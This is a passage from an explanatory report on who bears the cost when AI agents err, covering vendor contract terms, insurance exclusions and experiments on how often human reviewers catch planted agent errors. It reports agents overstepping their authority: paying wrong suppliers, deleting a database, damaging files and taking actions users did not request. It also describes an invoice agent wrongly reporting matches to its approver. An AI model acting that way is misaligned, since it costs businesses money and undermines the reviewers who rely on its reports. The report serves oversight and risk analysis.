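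- The contract excludes lost profits, lost data and indirect losses. The €40,000 might count as a direct loss, but the cost of a halted production line probably would not.
- The contract caps the vendor's total liability at the fees, so the company could recover at most €24,000 even if it won on every other point.

If an agent wrongly authorises a supplier payment, the vendor often isn't responsible for the loss, even if the customer configured the agent correctly, according to Clifford Chance. Reworked, a trade publication, argues that disclaiming this responsibility made commercial sense when a person reviewed every output before acting on it. Nobody does that review when an agent pays invoices overnight.

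Vendors have a reasonable case for some limit on their liability. The invoice agent in the earlier example handles about €20.6 million a month, and the customer decides which accounts and sums it can reach. A vendor that guaranteed every payment would have to charge far more than €24,000 a year.

A company that buys an off-the-shelf product may be unable to negotiate the contract. Clifford Chance advises companies with weak contractual protection to consider whether they want agents to make high-stakes decisions. It also recommends human review of any action with legal, financial or regulatory consequences. That would include every invoice, so a company with thousands of them would need payment limits as well. Weak contractual protection is a reason to limit even an accurate agent, because the company may have to bear the whole cost of its rare mistakes.

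### What large vendors' terms say in 2026

The standard terms of four large vendors also leave most of this risk with customers. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer must judge where human review is appropriate. Anthropic supplies its services "as is", excludes indirect losses and limits its liability to the previous 12 months' fees. That limit doesn't apply to its indemnity for intellectual property claims, such as a copyright claim over Claude's output, but it would apply to a customer's losses if its agent paid a fraudster.

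OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, make customers responsible for what its personal agents (called Dots) and related features do on their behalf, including any purchases and payments. Customers must also provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences. Google Cloud makes the customer "solely responsible" for an agent's actions, for deciding what it can access and for supervising it in live use.

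Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has the terms closest to the invoice agent's case. They cover AgentCore Payments, a preview service that carries messages between customers' agents, digital wallets and sellers. AWS added them in May 2026, according to *Change record* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. AWS requires customers to test and monitor their use of the service and to add appropriate safeguards, "such as human-in-the-loop". It also makes them "solely responsible for any transactions, disputes, or payments liability". An approval gate may prevent some wrong payments, but it gives the customer no right to recover the rest from AWS.

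Customers have even less protection when they try a product before its general release. Google Cloud limits its liability for such products to the lower of $25,000 and the contract's normal limit. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for beta services to the lower of $1,000 and 12 months' fees. A finance department that tries a preview should therefore have its staff make any real payments.

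None of the four vendors' terms requires a person to approve every action. The vendors leave that decision to the customer, along with most of the cost of a wrong decision. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms but rarely publish them, so the standard terms show the vendors' opening positions and may not match every signed contract.

### Contracts modelled on outsourcing

Companies have long hired outside firms to process invoices, under contracts that define the work and who pays for mistakes. *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, proposes adapting those contracts for agents that a vendor builds for a particular job, where the customer has little control over how the agent works. If the customer builds its own agent with a vendor's general-purpose tools, the vendor has a stronger argument that the customer should be responsible for the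 agent.

| Subject | Usual software contract | Outsourcing-style contract |
|---|---|---|
| What the vendor supplies | Access to a platform | Defined tasks, within a delegation of authority |
| Quality | "As is" | Work to a professional standard, as if people had done it |
| Service level | The platform is available 99.99% of the time | For example, 99% of invoices processed correctly |
| Claims by outsiders | Intellectual property only | Also claims caused by the agent exceeding its authority |
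| Records | A general security report | Decision logs that the customer can audit |

A delegation of authority can help get an agent approved internally, and in the contract it also becomes a standard for judging the vendor. The vendor would warrant that the agent stays within its authority and follows the rules on when to ask a person. Mayer Brown expects vendors to give this warranty more readily if the limits are precise. A company might therefore get better terms for an agent that can pay only matched invoices under €5,000 than for one with general authority to "manage payments".

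Service levels based on results are better than ones based on uptime, but 99 per cent can be a low standard. The agent in the earlier example would meet it exactly and still make €206,000 of wrong payments a month. The company could ask for a stricter standard for large invoices, where one mistake costs more.

If the vendor misses the target, the company may not get much compensation either. The usual remedy is a service credit, a discount on the vendor's bill. For a company that pays €2,000 a month, a 10 per cent credit is worth €200. Some vendors want credits to be the only remedy for poor performance, so the company has to check that it isn't giving up the right to claim its actual losses.

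To prove that the agent exceeded its authority, the company needs logs showing which documents the agent read, which payment it requested and whether it asked for approval. *Agentic AI*, by the New Zealand law firm Buddle Findlay, recommends that contracts require logs people can readily understand. It also raises the question of who should be liable if an outside source gives the agent false information. The parties need to settle that question before it happens.

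Faegre Drinker, an American law firm, suggests that the vendor could go further by running the agent itself and selling the customer the finished work. The vendor would remain responsible for the quality of that work, as a conventional service company would.

In *Agentic AI contracts*, the Australian law firm Lander & Rogers doubts that vendors will take responsibility for everything an agent does, but thinks they may accept liability for failing to monitor it, test it or keep recent backups. Under such a contract, the customer would have a claim if the vendor skipped a promised test, but perhaps not if the agent passed the test and then made a mistake.

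Smaller vendors may agree to better terms because each customer matters more to them. But they often depend on a large model developer that won't accept the same responsibilities. If a small vendor promises to cover losses up to €500,000 but can recover only the fees it paid for the model, it has to pay the rest itself. Procurement staff should check whether the vendor has enough money or insurance to keep its promise.

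These are law firms' proposals, and they do not show how often vendors accept such terms. The four large vendors' standard terms are still much closer to the usual software contract.

### Two wrong payments

Mayer Brown suggests that customers offer some exceptions in return for a wider indemnity. The vendor wouldn't have to cover claims caused by the customer's faulty data or poor configuration, or by an action that the agent escalated and the customer's reviewer explicitly approved.

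Suppose the company's contract allows the agent to pay an invoice without approval if it matches the order and the supplier's 30-day total stays under €5,000. Under the contract, the agent must refer all other payments to the finance manager.

Two suppliers have similar names, and the agent confuses them twice. On Monday it sends €4,800 to the wrong one without asking, because it has wrongly recorded a match and that supplier has received nothing else in the past 30 days. On Tuesday it proposes sending the same supplier €6,400, and the manager approves. That supplier then goes bankrupt. The right supplier still claims payment, plus €300 in late charges for each invoice.

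| | €6,400, approved by the manager | €4,800, paid without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent exceed its authority? | No, it asked as required | Yes, because the payment didn't match the order |
| Who covers the late charges? | The company | The vendor, under the indemnity |
| Who bears the lost payment? | Probably the company | The vendor, if the company proves a breach of warranty, up to the cap |

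The indemnity covers only claims by outsiders, so it does not cover the late charges and the lost payments, which are the company's own losses. To recover them, the company has to show that the vendor broke a promise, such as the warranty that the agent would stay within its authority.

The company could still argue that the warranty covers the €6,400. The agent wrongly reported to the manager that the invoice matched, which may fall short of a professional standard of work. Mayer Brown's exception limits the indemnity and does not mention the warranty. But the vendor would probably answer that the manager's approval caused the loss, so the contract should state whether approval also rules out a warranty claim.

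Whether the company can recover the €4,800 depends on the wording of the delegation of authority. If it said only that the agent "may pay up to €5,000", the agent would have acted within its authority even though it paid the wrong supplier. The indemnity wouldn't apply, and the company would have to rely on the vendor's general promise of professional work. The company could also lose its claim if a clerk had mixed up the two suppliers' records, because the vendor could blame faulty data.

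### When approval moves the loss to the customer

A manager who must approve payments may catch a mistake, but if the manager misses it, the company can lose its claim against the vendor. A second Mayer Brown article, *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), says that the party with the right and the practical ability to make a decision should generally bear more of the risk. A vendor can't train the customer's finance manager or check how carefully the manager reads. Without an exception for approved payments, the customer could approve anything at the vendor's expense.

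A manager who has 45 seconds for each invoice and sees only the word "matched" has the right to refuse a payment but is unlikely to spot an error. The vendor may also control how often the agent asks for human review. If the agent escalates every doubtful case, the vendor reduces its own liability, but the customer's reviewers grow tired and less careful.

A fairer exception would apply only if the approval screen showed the original documents and the reviewer could have seen the mistake in them. The company could also set a limit on unnecessary escalations. Mayer Brown lists the rate at which an agent hands work to people as one measure a contract can use.

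The gate reduces the company's own losses only if reviewers prevent a larger share of them than the vendor would otherwise repay. Suppose reviewers prevent a share *c* of losses, and the vendor would repay a share *r* if nobody had approved the payments. The company then bears 1 − *r* of the losses without the gate and 1 − *c* with it, assuming the vendor repays nothing that a reviewer approved. To save the company money overall, the gate must reduce losses by enough to cover the cost of the reviewers' time.

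In the earlier example, the agent made eight wrong payments of €20,000 a month, and reviewers caught 80 per cent of them:

| Arrangement | Total monthly loss | Vendor bears | Company bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval, vendor repays nothing | €160,000 | €0 | €160,000 |
| No approval, vendor repays 90% | €160,000 | €144,000 | €16,000 |
| Approval, reviewers catch 80% | €32,000 | €0 | €32,000 |

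Under the generous contract, the company would be €16,000 a month better off without the gate, because the vendor would pay for most of the mistakes.

Few vendors are likely to offer such generous terms. Without approval, the large wrong payments would total €1.92 million a year, and a €24,000 cap would cover just over 1 per cent of that. Some contracts set a higher limit, called a "super cap", for particular kinds of loss. Even a €500,000 super cap would cover only about 26 per cent, so reviewers who catch 80 per cent of these payments would still save the company money. If they caught only 20 per cent, the company would lose more with the approval step than without it.

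Mayer Brown notes that neither side can model these risks well, because the technology is new and its results vary. The company should at least measure how many planted errors its reviewers catch before it agrees to bear the losses from everything they approve.

### Claims that the contract can't settle

A contract between the company and its vendor doesn't bind anyone else. The unpaid supplier never accepted the vendor's liability cap, so it can still demand its money from the company. A tribunal could similarly hold the company responsible to a rejected job applicant or a misled customer, whatever the vendor had agreed to repay. Clifford Chance also notes that some laws prevent businesses from excluding certain liabilities, such as for death or injury caused by negligence.

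The company also has an agreement with its bank. PromptArmor, a security vendor, reports that JPMorgan Chase's terms make users responsible for an agent even "if it performs unintended actions or exceeds the authority you gave it". If a bank applies such a term, the company can't reverse a €50,000 payment by showing that the agent's limit was €5,000. A limit in the bank's own software would be more useful, because the bank would refuse the payment.

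The EU's new Product Liability Directive will protect some people who never signed a contract with the vendor. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and lets an injured person claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving negligence. The manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude this liability to the injured person. A company that substantially modifies an agent outside the original manufacturer's control can itself become liable as a manufacturer.

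Under the directive, someone else's mistake doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. Suppose a defective agent proposes mixing two dangerous chemicals, a laboratory manager approves, and the reaction burns a technician. The manager's approval wouldn't excuse the vendor from compensating the technician, although national law might let the vendor recover part of the money from the laboratory. An approved-action exception can divide the cost between the two businesses without removing the technician's claim.

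The directive doesn't cover the wrong payments. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used professionally. The manufacturer that lost €40,000 couldn't claim, and neither could a freelance designer whose only loss was a late payment. PocketOS couldn't have used it to recover the cost of its deleted database either.

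### Exclusions in liability insurance

Insurance could cover some of the losses that vendors won't, but insurers are also becoming more cautious about AI. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that many insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced optional generative AI exclusions for commercial general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims by outsiders.

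CG 40 47, the broadest form the sources describe, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big I, an American association of insurance agents, gives the definition of generative AI as a machine-learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". An agent built on a language model would almost certainly meet this definition.

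Insurers have become more interested in the exclusions since then. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes lawyer Alana McMullin, who has seen more insurers file with state regulators to use the exclusions. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have moved from discussing AI exclusions to implementing them. Neither report shows what share of policies now contain one, so a company has to check its own policy, especially at renewal.

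Even without the exclusion, a general liability policy wouldn't normally cover the invoice agent sending money to the wrong supplier, because that isn't bodily injury, property damage or libel. The exclusion matters more if the agent emails a supplier's customers and falsely accuses the supplier of fraud.

The cover might not be restored even if a clerk approves the email. According to the law firm Fenwick, the exclusion applies to injury "arising out of, or attributable to" generative AI. An insurer could argue that a libel in an email the agent drafted arose from AI, even if a clerk sent it. As with the approved payment, human review could make the harm less likely but leave the company to pay for whatever the reviewer missed.

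The company would need other insurance for lost payments. A crime policy may cover money stolen through fraud, although some insurers pay only if staff verified the payment instructions, for instance by phoning the supplier. It may not cover the two payments to the wrong supplier, because nobody committed a crime. A company should describe both situations to its insurer and ask for written confirmation of whether each is covered.

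### Insurance written for AI

Fenwick says that insurers more often exclude AI than expressly cover it. It compares this to the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers first excluded hacking losses from ordinary policies and later sold separate cover for them. Some dedicated AI cover already exists. The reinsurer Munich Re sells policies that pay if an AI system performs below an agreed level. A vendor could use such a policy to support a promise that its agent will process 99 per cent of invoices correctly, but the company using the agent would still bear the cost of errors in the remaining 1 per cent.

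Human oversight can affect insurance even if the policy doesn't require a particular approval gate. Insurers ask applicants how they control payments, and may refuse a claim or cancel a policy if the answers were wrong. If the company tells its insurer that a manager approves every payment of €5,000 or more, it should notify the insurer before raising the threshold. Raising it could save 53 hours of review a month, but if the insurer hasn't been told, the company could lose its cover for the payments that nobody checks any more.

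## Do human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes?

People who review an agent's work catch some of its mistakes, but often fewer than an approval process relies on them to catch. In four experiments from 2026, the share caught ranged from 14 per cent among testers answering a coding agent's permission requests to 76 per cent among people whose screen explained what each action would do. None of the groups compared in these experiments reached the 80 per cent assumed in the invoice calculations.

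### What a reviewer needs

Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), written after fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, names four parts of effective oversight: knowing what the system can and can't do, seeing what it does, being able to control it, and stepping in early enough.

To stop a false €6,400 invoice, a finance manager needs to know what a false invoice looks like and to have the original documents, time to check the invoice against them, and the authority to refuse payment. The manager also needs a workable alternative to paying. If a refusal would delay a delivery of parts and nobody can phone the supplier until Monday, approving the payment may look safer.

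Many approval screens offer only yes or no. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use a web-browsing agent. Four wanted to be able to suggest another option when the agent asked for approval.

Reviewers may also be unable to see what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and links 105 of them to problems with user review. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the agent had asked for approval, but the request showed a command without its effect on the files.

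### Lost skill, misplaced trust and fatigue

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a machine can do, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. An accounts clerk who checks every invoice might know that one supplier never bills before the 20th of the month. After two years of seeing only the invoices an agent escalates, the clerk may not notice that a bill from that supplier is early.

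Automation bias can affect even a skilled reviewer on the first day. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when a manager overlooks a doubtful invoice that the agent didn't flag. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a manager approves an invoice marked "matched" although the screen shows the wrong quantity.

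Approval fatigue comes from the number of requests. A manager approving invoices may read the fifth of the morning properly and only glance at the eightieth, even though they are no less skilled and trust the agent no more than before.

Fatigue and loss of skill need different remedies. A break may restore a tired reviewer's attention, but it won't bring back lost skills. Sending reviewers fewer cases should reduce fatigue, but it also gives them less practice.

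### Whether oversight wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues combine these problems into one argument, that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than people can read them, so people fall back on shortcuts, such as approving whatever sounds fluent. They then get less practice at the judgement that oversight requires and become more likely to approve the next mistake.

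They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training could favour confident summaries that discourage checking.

The evidence on agents comes mainly from interviews and developers' own accounts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers. According to Mitchell and colleagues, these developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

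Much of the other evidence is about different technology, including studies of operators of older automated systems, clinicians who receive repeated alerts, and people who wrote essays with a chatbot while researchers measured their brain activity. Approving payments is unlike writing an essay, so these studies make the argument plausible but don't confirm it.

The interviews show that people take shortcuts, not that their skills decline. To show a decline, researchers would have to test the same reviewers before and after months of work with agents.

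In a weaker test, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026, *Looks Fine to Me*) had 36 programmers review a coding agent's work. Programmers who often delegated work to AI were no worse at finding hidden defects than those who rarely did. But with so few participants, a moderate effect could easily go undetected, and the frequent users might have been better programmers to begin with.

Reviewers can get better at catching mistakes, but there is good reason not to rely on this. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers found nearly twice as many defects in the second half of the session, after learning how they had done in the first. But Mitchell and colleagues argue that adapting to agents is harder than adapting to search engines was, because a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks for permission partway through a plan that the person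 has to keep track of. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.

### What happened when researchers planted errors

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest of the four experiments. Each of 1,053 paid testers used the coding agent in a test environment and at some point saw a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary permission request. Dissanayake and colleagues gave programmers code that passed the available checks but broke one of the requirements.

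In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers decided whether to approve an agent's office tasks, half of which broke the user's instructions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

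| Experiment | What reviewers did | Share caught | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Approved or refused commands | 14% | 89% for an automated check |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Looked for a hidden defect and fixed it | 28% in round one | 51% in round two, after feedback |
| Hossain and colleagues | Approved or refused actions on an ordinary screen | 45% | 76% on a screen showing history and consequences |
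| Yan | Approved or refused every action | 60% | 54% with automated screening, 40% with rules the users wrote |

The rates can't be used to rank the groups of reviewers, because the errors differed so much. Even within the programming experiment, success ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another.

In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5 per cent of those shown after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. The testers also had no real project at risk. Anthropic sells the agent and used the results to justify replacing most manual approvals with the automated check, so an independent replication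 would be valuable.

The programming experiment shows more clearly where a review goes wrong. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to calculate a customer's balance but ignored refunds. A programmer could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should have produced a balance of zero.

In 65 of 71 attempts at tasks with hidden defects, the programmers did some checking beyond the required test. In 23 of those 65, the extra check was too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example. They produced evidence of the defect in 35 of the 71 attempts, but in five of these they didn't understand the evidence they saw.

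Beginners resolved 17 per cent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. When people missed a defect, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79 per cent of the time, so asking reviewers whether they are sure is unlikely to reveal much. Time spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where people resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't.

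Hossain and colleagues tested what reviewers need to see. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks normal, but the file contains individual invoice rows, which a reviewer can't discover from the request alone.

With an ordinary approval request, people approved 55 per cent of the forbidden actions. This fell to 43 per cent when the screen gave the exact details of the action, and to 33 per cent when it also showed the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps. It fell to 24 per cent when the screen reorganised the same facts around the action's consequence, but the last drop could be due to chance.

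The better screen raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 33, and people approved fewer of the legitimate actions (86 per cent instead of 92 per cent). Reviewers might do worse in real work, where far fewer than half of the requests are forbidden and they have less reason to be suspicious.

More explanation doesn't always help reviewers catch mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve people judged whether the agent's answers were correct. They were right 77 per cent of the time with the new interface and 73 per cent with the old one, a difference too small to mean much. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. In an earlier study by the same team, people often said they had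 accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

Two other studies suggest that people catch some kinds of error better than others. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 29 per cent of the ratings that were off by two points and 55 per cent of those off by four. They also challenged 10 per cent of the correct ratings.

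In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with several agents on three real experiments. The person detected 12 per cent of one group of agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26 per cent in the third. Agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. A person who catches only a minority of the errors can therefore still be useful, if other checks would miss those errors.

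### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93 per cent, and in August 2026 Anthropic reported 97 per cent.

Neither figure proves that users are careless, because most requests are probably safe. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are dangerous. A careful user who refuses all 10, along with 20 harmless ones, accepts 97 per cent, and so does a careless user who refuses only one of the 10, along with 29 harmless ones. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous, so the experiment with planted commands is much better evidence of inattention.

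A high approval rate doesn't prove that users trust the agent either. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews when they were short of time. A vendor could therefore be wrong to treat those clicks as a preference for fewer checks.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, and considers this a sign that they examine plans more closely than single requests. That may be true, but users can also reject a sound plan because they want the work done another way. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a deployment of another coding tool in which engineers approved 82 per cent of plans, and cautions that approval alone doesn't show how carefully anyone read the plan.

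### Green's objection to human oversight policies

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded that people generally can't do the oversight these policies require. Green also concluded that the policies make matters worse, because the promise of a human check reassures people that a flawed system is safe to use, and because the policies shift responsibility from the officials who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

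Police in London believed a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they really were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode tools that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and more people stayed in jail as a result. A reviewer who often disagrees with a system is therefore not necessarily correcting its mistakes. Some evidence is more encouraging, including a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

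Green argues that officials should improve an algorithm or stop using it if they trust it only because people will frequently overrule it. Green would also require an agency to justify its decision in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before adopting an algorithm.

Most of this evidence is about predictions that a judge can't check, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, whereas a finance manager can look up whether 80 or 100 parts arrived. Even a weak reviewer can be worth paying for when mistakes are expensive. If the invoice agent makes eight wrong payments a month, each of €20,000, a manager who catches only 40 per cent of them still prevents about €64,000 in wrong payments a month.

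The objection is much stronger when an organisation gives an agent more power because a person will check its work. Suppose a committee raises the agent's payment limit from €5,000 to €50,000, provided a manager approves the larger payments. If the manager catches only one false invoice in seven, the company would probably have been safer with the old limit. The same problem arises in US federal hiring, where an agency can skip an impact assessment if an official decides independently of the AI. Green's demand for evidence that the oversight works is reasonable in both cases. An organisation can meet it by planting errors to test the reviewer before relying on them.

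### Which remedies researchers have tested

The most data is available on automated screening. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model checks risky types of action before they run. In an early evaluation, Anthropic found that this model blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. Some of those 52 cases were included because an employee had refused the action, so people sometimes catch what the software would let through.

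In the later experiment, though, adding a person to the automated check made little difference. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Together they would have stopped 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the check alone. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. These results are for coding commands, so a company screening payments this way would need to run its own test.

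The effect of sending reviewers fewer requests is harder to assess. In Yan's experiment, one group approved or refused all 18 actions, while another saw only the 10 that an automated check had passed on, including all seven that exceeded the user's instructions. The first group blocked 60 per cent of those seven and the second 54 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Sending fewer requests would save the company time, but it didn't make the reviewers more careful. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence of what would happen over a full working day.

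A third group wrote their own rules in advance for how an agent could spend money, send information, delete things and read private data. 81 per cent of the rules required the agent to ask them each time. When it asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since a traveller might be glad to have an agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Still, prohibiting an action in advance is a more reliable way to prevent it than planning to refuse it later.

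Independent checking has shown promise in one very small test. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) planted errors in a research paper produced by an AI agent and gave reviewers an hour to find them. Four reviewers who had the paper and its code found an average of 0.25 planted errors. Another four, who could also question a separate auditing agent with access to the full research record, found an average of 3.5. The auditing agent could trace a claim back to the step that produced it, which would be slow work for a person. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because each group had only four people.

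Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output during normal work and treating missed ones as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training. Planted errors clearly work as a measurement, since the experiments depend on them, but it is less certain that they also keep people alert. In the programming experiment, the improvement from 28 to 51 per cent came after people saw their results, but there was no group without feedback, so practice could explain some of it.

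Any extra alertness after a visible failure may not last long. Programmers resolved a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after the failure, and in one of 11 when they had one correct piece of work in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, but the result suggests that planting one false invoice a quarter wouldn't keep a manager watchful.

A company also needs to plant enough errors to measure the catch rate precisely. If a manager catches 16 out of 20, the true catch rate could be from about 56 to 94 per cent. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71 to 87 per cent. The planted invoices must be as hard to spot as the false ones that occur in normal work, or the manager's score will be too high. The company should also tell staff how it will use the results. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that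 employers could turn it into a performance target.

Rotation, breaks and separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits from an approval are still only proposals for overseeing agents. They are based on research into fatigue and older automation, and none of the experiments discussed here tested them. A company could test rotation cheaply by planting similar errors throughout the day and comparing the catch rates of managers who switch tasks every hour with those of managers who review invoices all morning.

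## Who answers when a supervised agent causes harm?

In the earlier contract example, the invoice agent confused two suppliers with similar names, and the finance manager approved a €6,400 payment to the wrong one. Asking who is responsible for that payment could mean four different things:

- Legal liability is the obligation to compensate somebody or pay a penalty. The company still owes the right supplier €6,400, whoever approved the mistake.
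- The duty to explain is the obligation to tell the people affected what happened and why. For invoices, this falls to the head of finance, who owns the process.
- The power to prevent is the practical ability to have stopped the payment. The manager could have refused it. But if the approval screen showed only "matched", whoever designed the screen could also have prevented the mistake by making it show both suppliers' names.
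- Blame inside the organisation decides who gets the warning letter. It will probably be the manager, whose name is on the approval.

When a supervised agent causes a supplier to lose money, the company can repay the supplier and still be unfair to the manager who oversaw the agent. It can also excuse the manager and leave the supplier with nobody who can explain the missing money.

### Power and blame at each placement

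The person held responsible for a mistake is often not the one who had the most power to prevent it. The blame column in the table below is a judgement based on accidents with older automated systems, because there is little evidence about whom companies discipline when an agent goes wrong.

| Oversight placement | Who could have prevented the harm | Who is likely to get the blame | Why they may differ |
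|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the scope beforehand | Whoever wrote the limits and granted the credentials | The clerk who started the run | The clerk couldn't narrow the agent's permissions |
| Approving a plan | The approver, if the plan showed the problem | The approver | The problem may have appeared only during the work |
| Approving single actions | The approver, and whoever set the workload and designed the screen | The approver | The approver may have had too little time or information |
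| Receiving escalated cases | The reviewer, for flagged cases; whoever wrote the triggers, for the rest | The reviewer | The reviewer never saw the unflagged cases |
| Monitoring with power to stop | The person watching, if the action was slow enough | The person watching | The action may have finished before anyone could react |
| Reviewing afterwards | The auditor, but only for repeats of the mistake | The auditor or the head of finance | The money had already left |

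A supervisor's blame for harm best matches their power to prevent it when they approve a small number of individual actions with the documents on screen. The match is worst when they monitor fast actions. It would be unfair to blame someone watching the nine-second deletion at PocketOS for failing to stop it, but whoever created the overly powerful token could have replaced it at any time beforehand.

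Blaming people who review work afterwards also gives them a reason not to look hard for mistakes. An auditor who expects trouble for finding a wrong payment late may search less carefully and miss errors the company needs to know about to fix the agent.

### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for the failure of a system they had only limited control over. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

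Elish's 2019 paper on the idea examines two accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut, and many early accounts blamed them for the accident. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, took over and stalled the aircraft.

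People made mistakes in both cases, but Elish argues that the design of the system made those mistakes likely and that public accounts focused on the last person to touch the controls.

This can affect legal liability too. In 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The backup driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had earlier decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Federal accident investigators found that the driver's inattention was the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. The driver had more control than Elish's term suggests, but Uber had chosen to put one person alone in a car for hours with almost nothing to do.

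### An employee who approves hundreds of actions a day

Suppose an employee has two hours a day to approve or refuse 400 actions by an agent, which allows 18 seconds for each. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people using the best approval screen took a median of 33 seconds. At that speed, 400 actions would take 3 hours and 40 minutes, so even a conscientious employee couldn't review them all carefully in the time available.

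Even a very good reviewer would soon approve a harmful request. If one request a day is harmful and the reviewer catches 80 per cent of harmful requests, the chance of catching every one in a month of 20 working days is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. A company that treated the first miss as misconduct would discipline almost every reviewer.

The term "moral crumple zone" therefore fits this employee, as long as someone else set the workload and chose what the screen shows. It doesn't fit a manager who gets ten requests a day, sees the wrong bank account on the screen and approves the payment anyway. It also doesn't fit someone who writes a script that approves everything, although the company should ask why the script seemed necessary.

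Elish's term also describes who gets blamed more accurately than who pays. Employers generally have to compensate outsiders for harm their employees cause at work, so the approver is more likely to lose a bonus or a job than to repay €6,400. The approval may still protect the vendor financially if the contract excuses it from claims over actions that the customer's reviewer approved.

One objection is that reviewers who never face blame have no reason to read what they approve. A company can address this by judging them on how they handled the evidence they had. It could reasonably discipline a manager for approving invoices without opening them, but not for missing one false invoice among 400 requests.

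### Approver, owner, organisation or vendor

The argument for holding the approver responsible is that this person had the last chance to stop the action and could see the particular case. Holding the approver responsible also means that one identifiable person answers for each decision. But the approver usually didn't choose the agent, its permissions or the number of approval requests, and has little power to change any of them.

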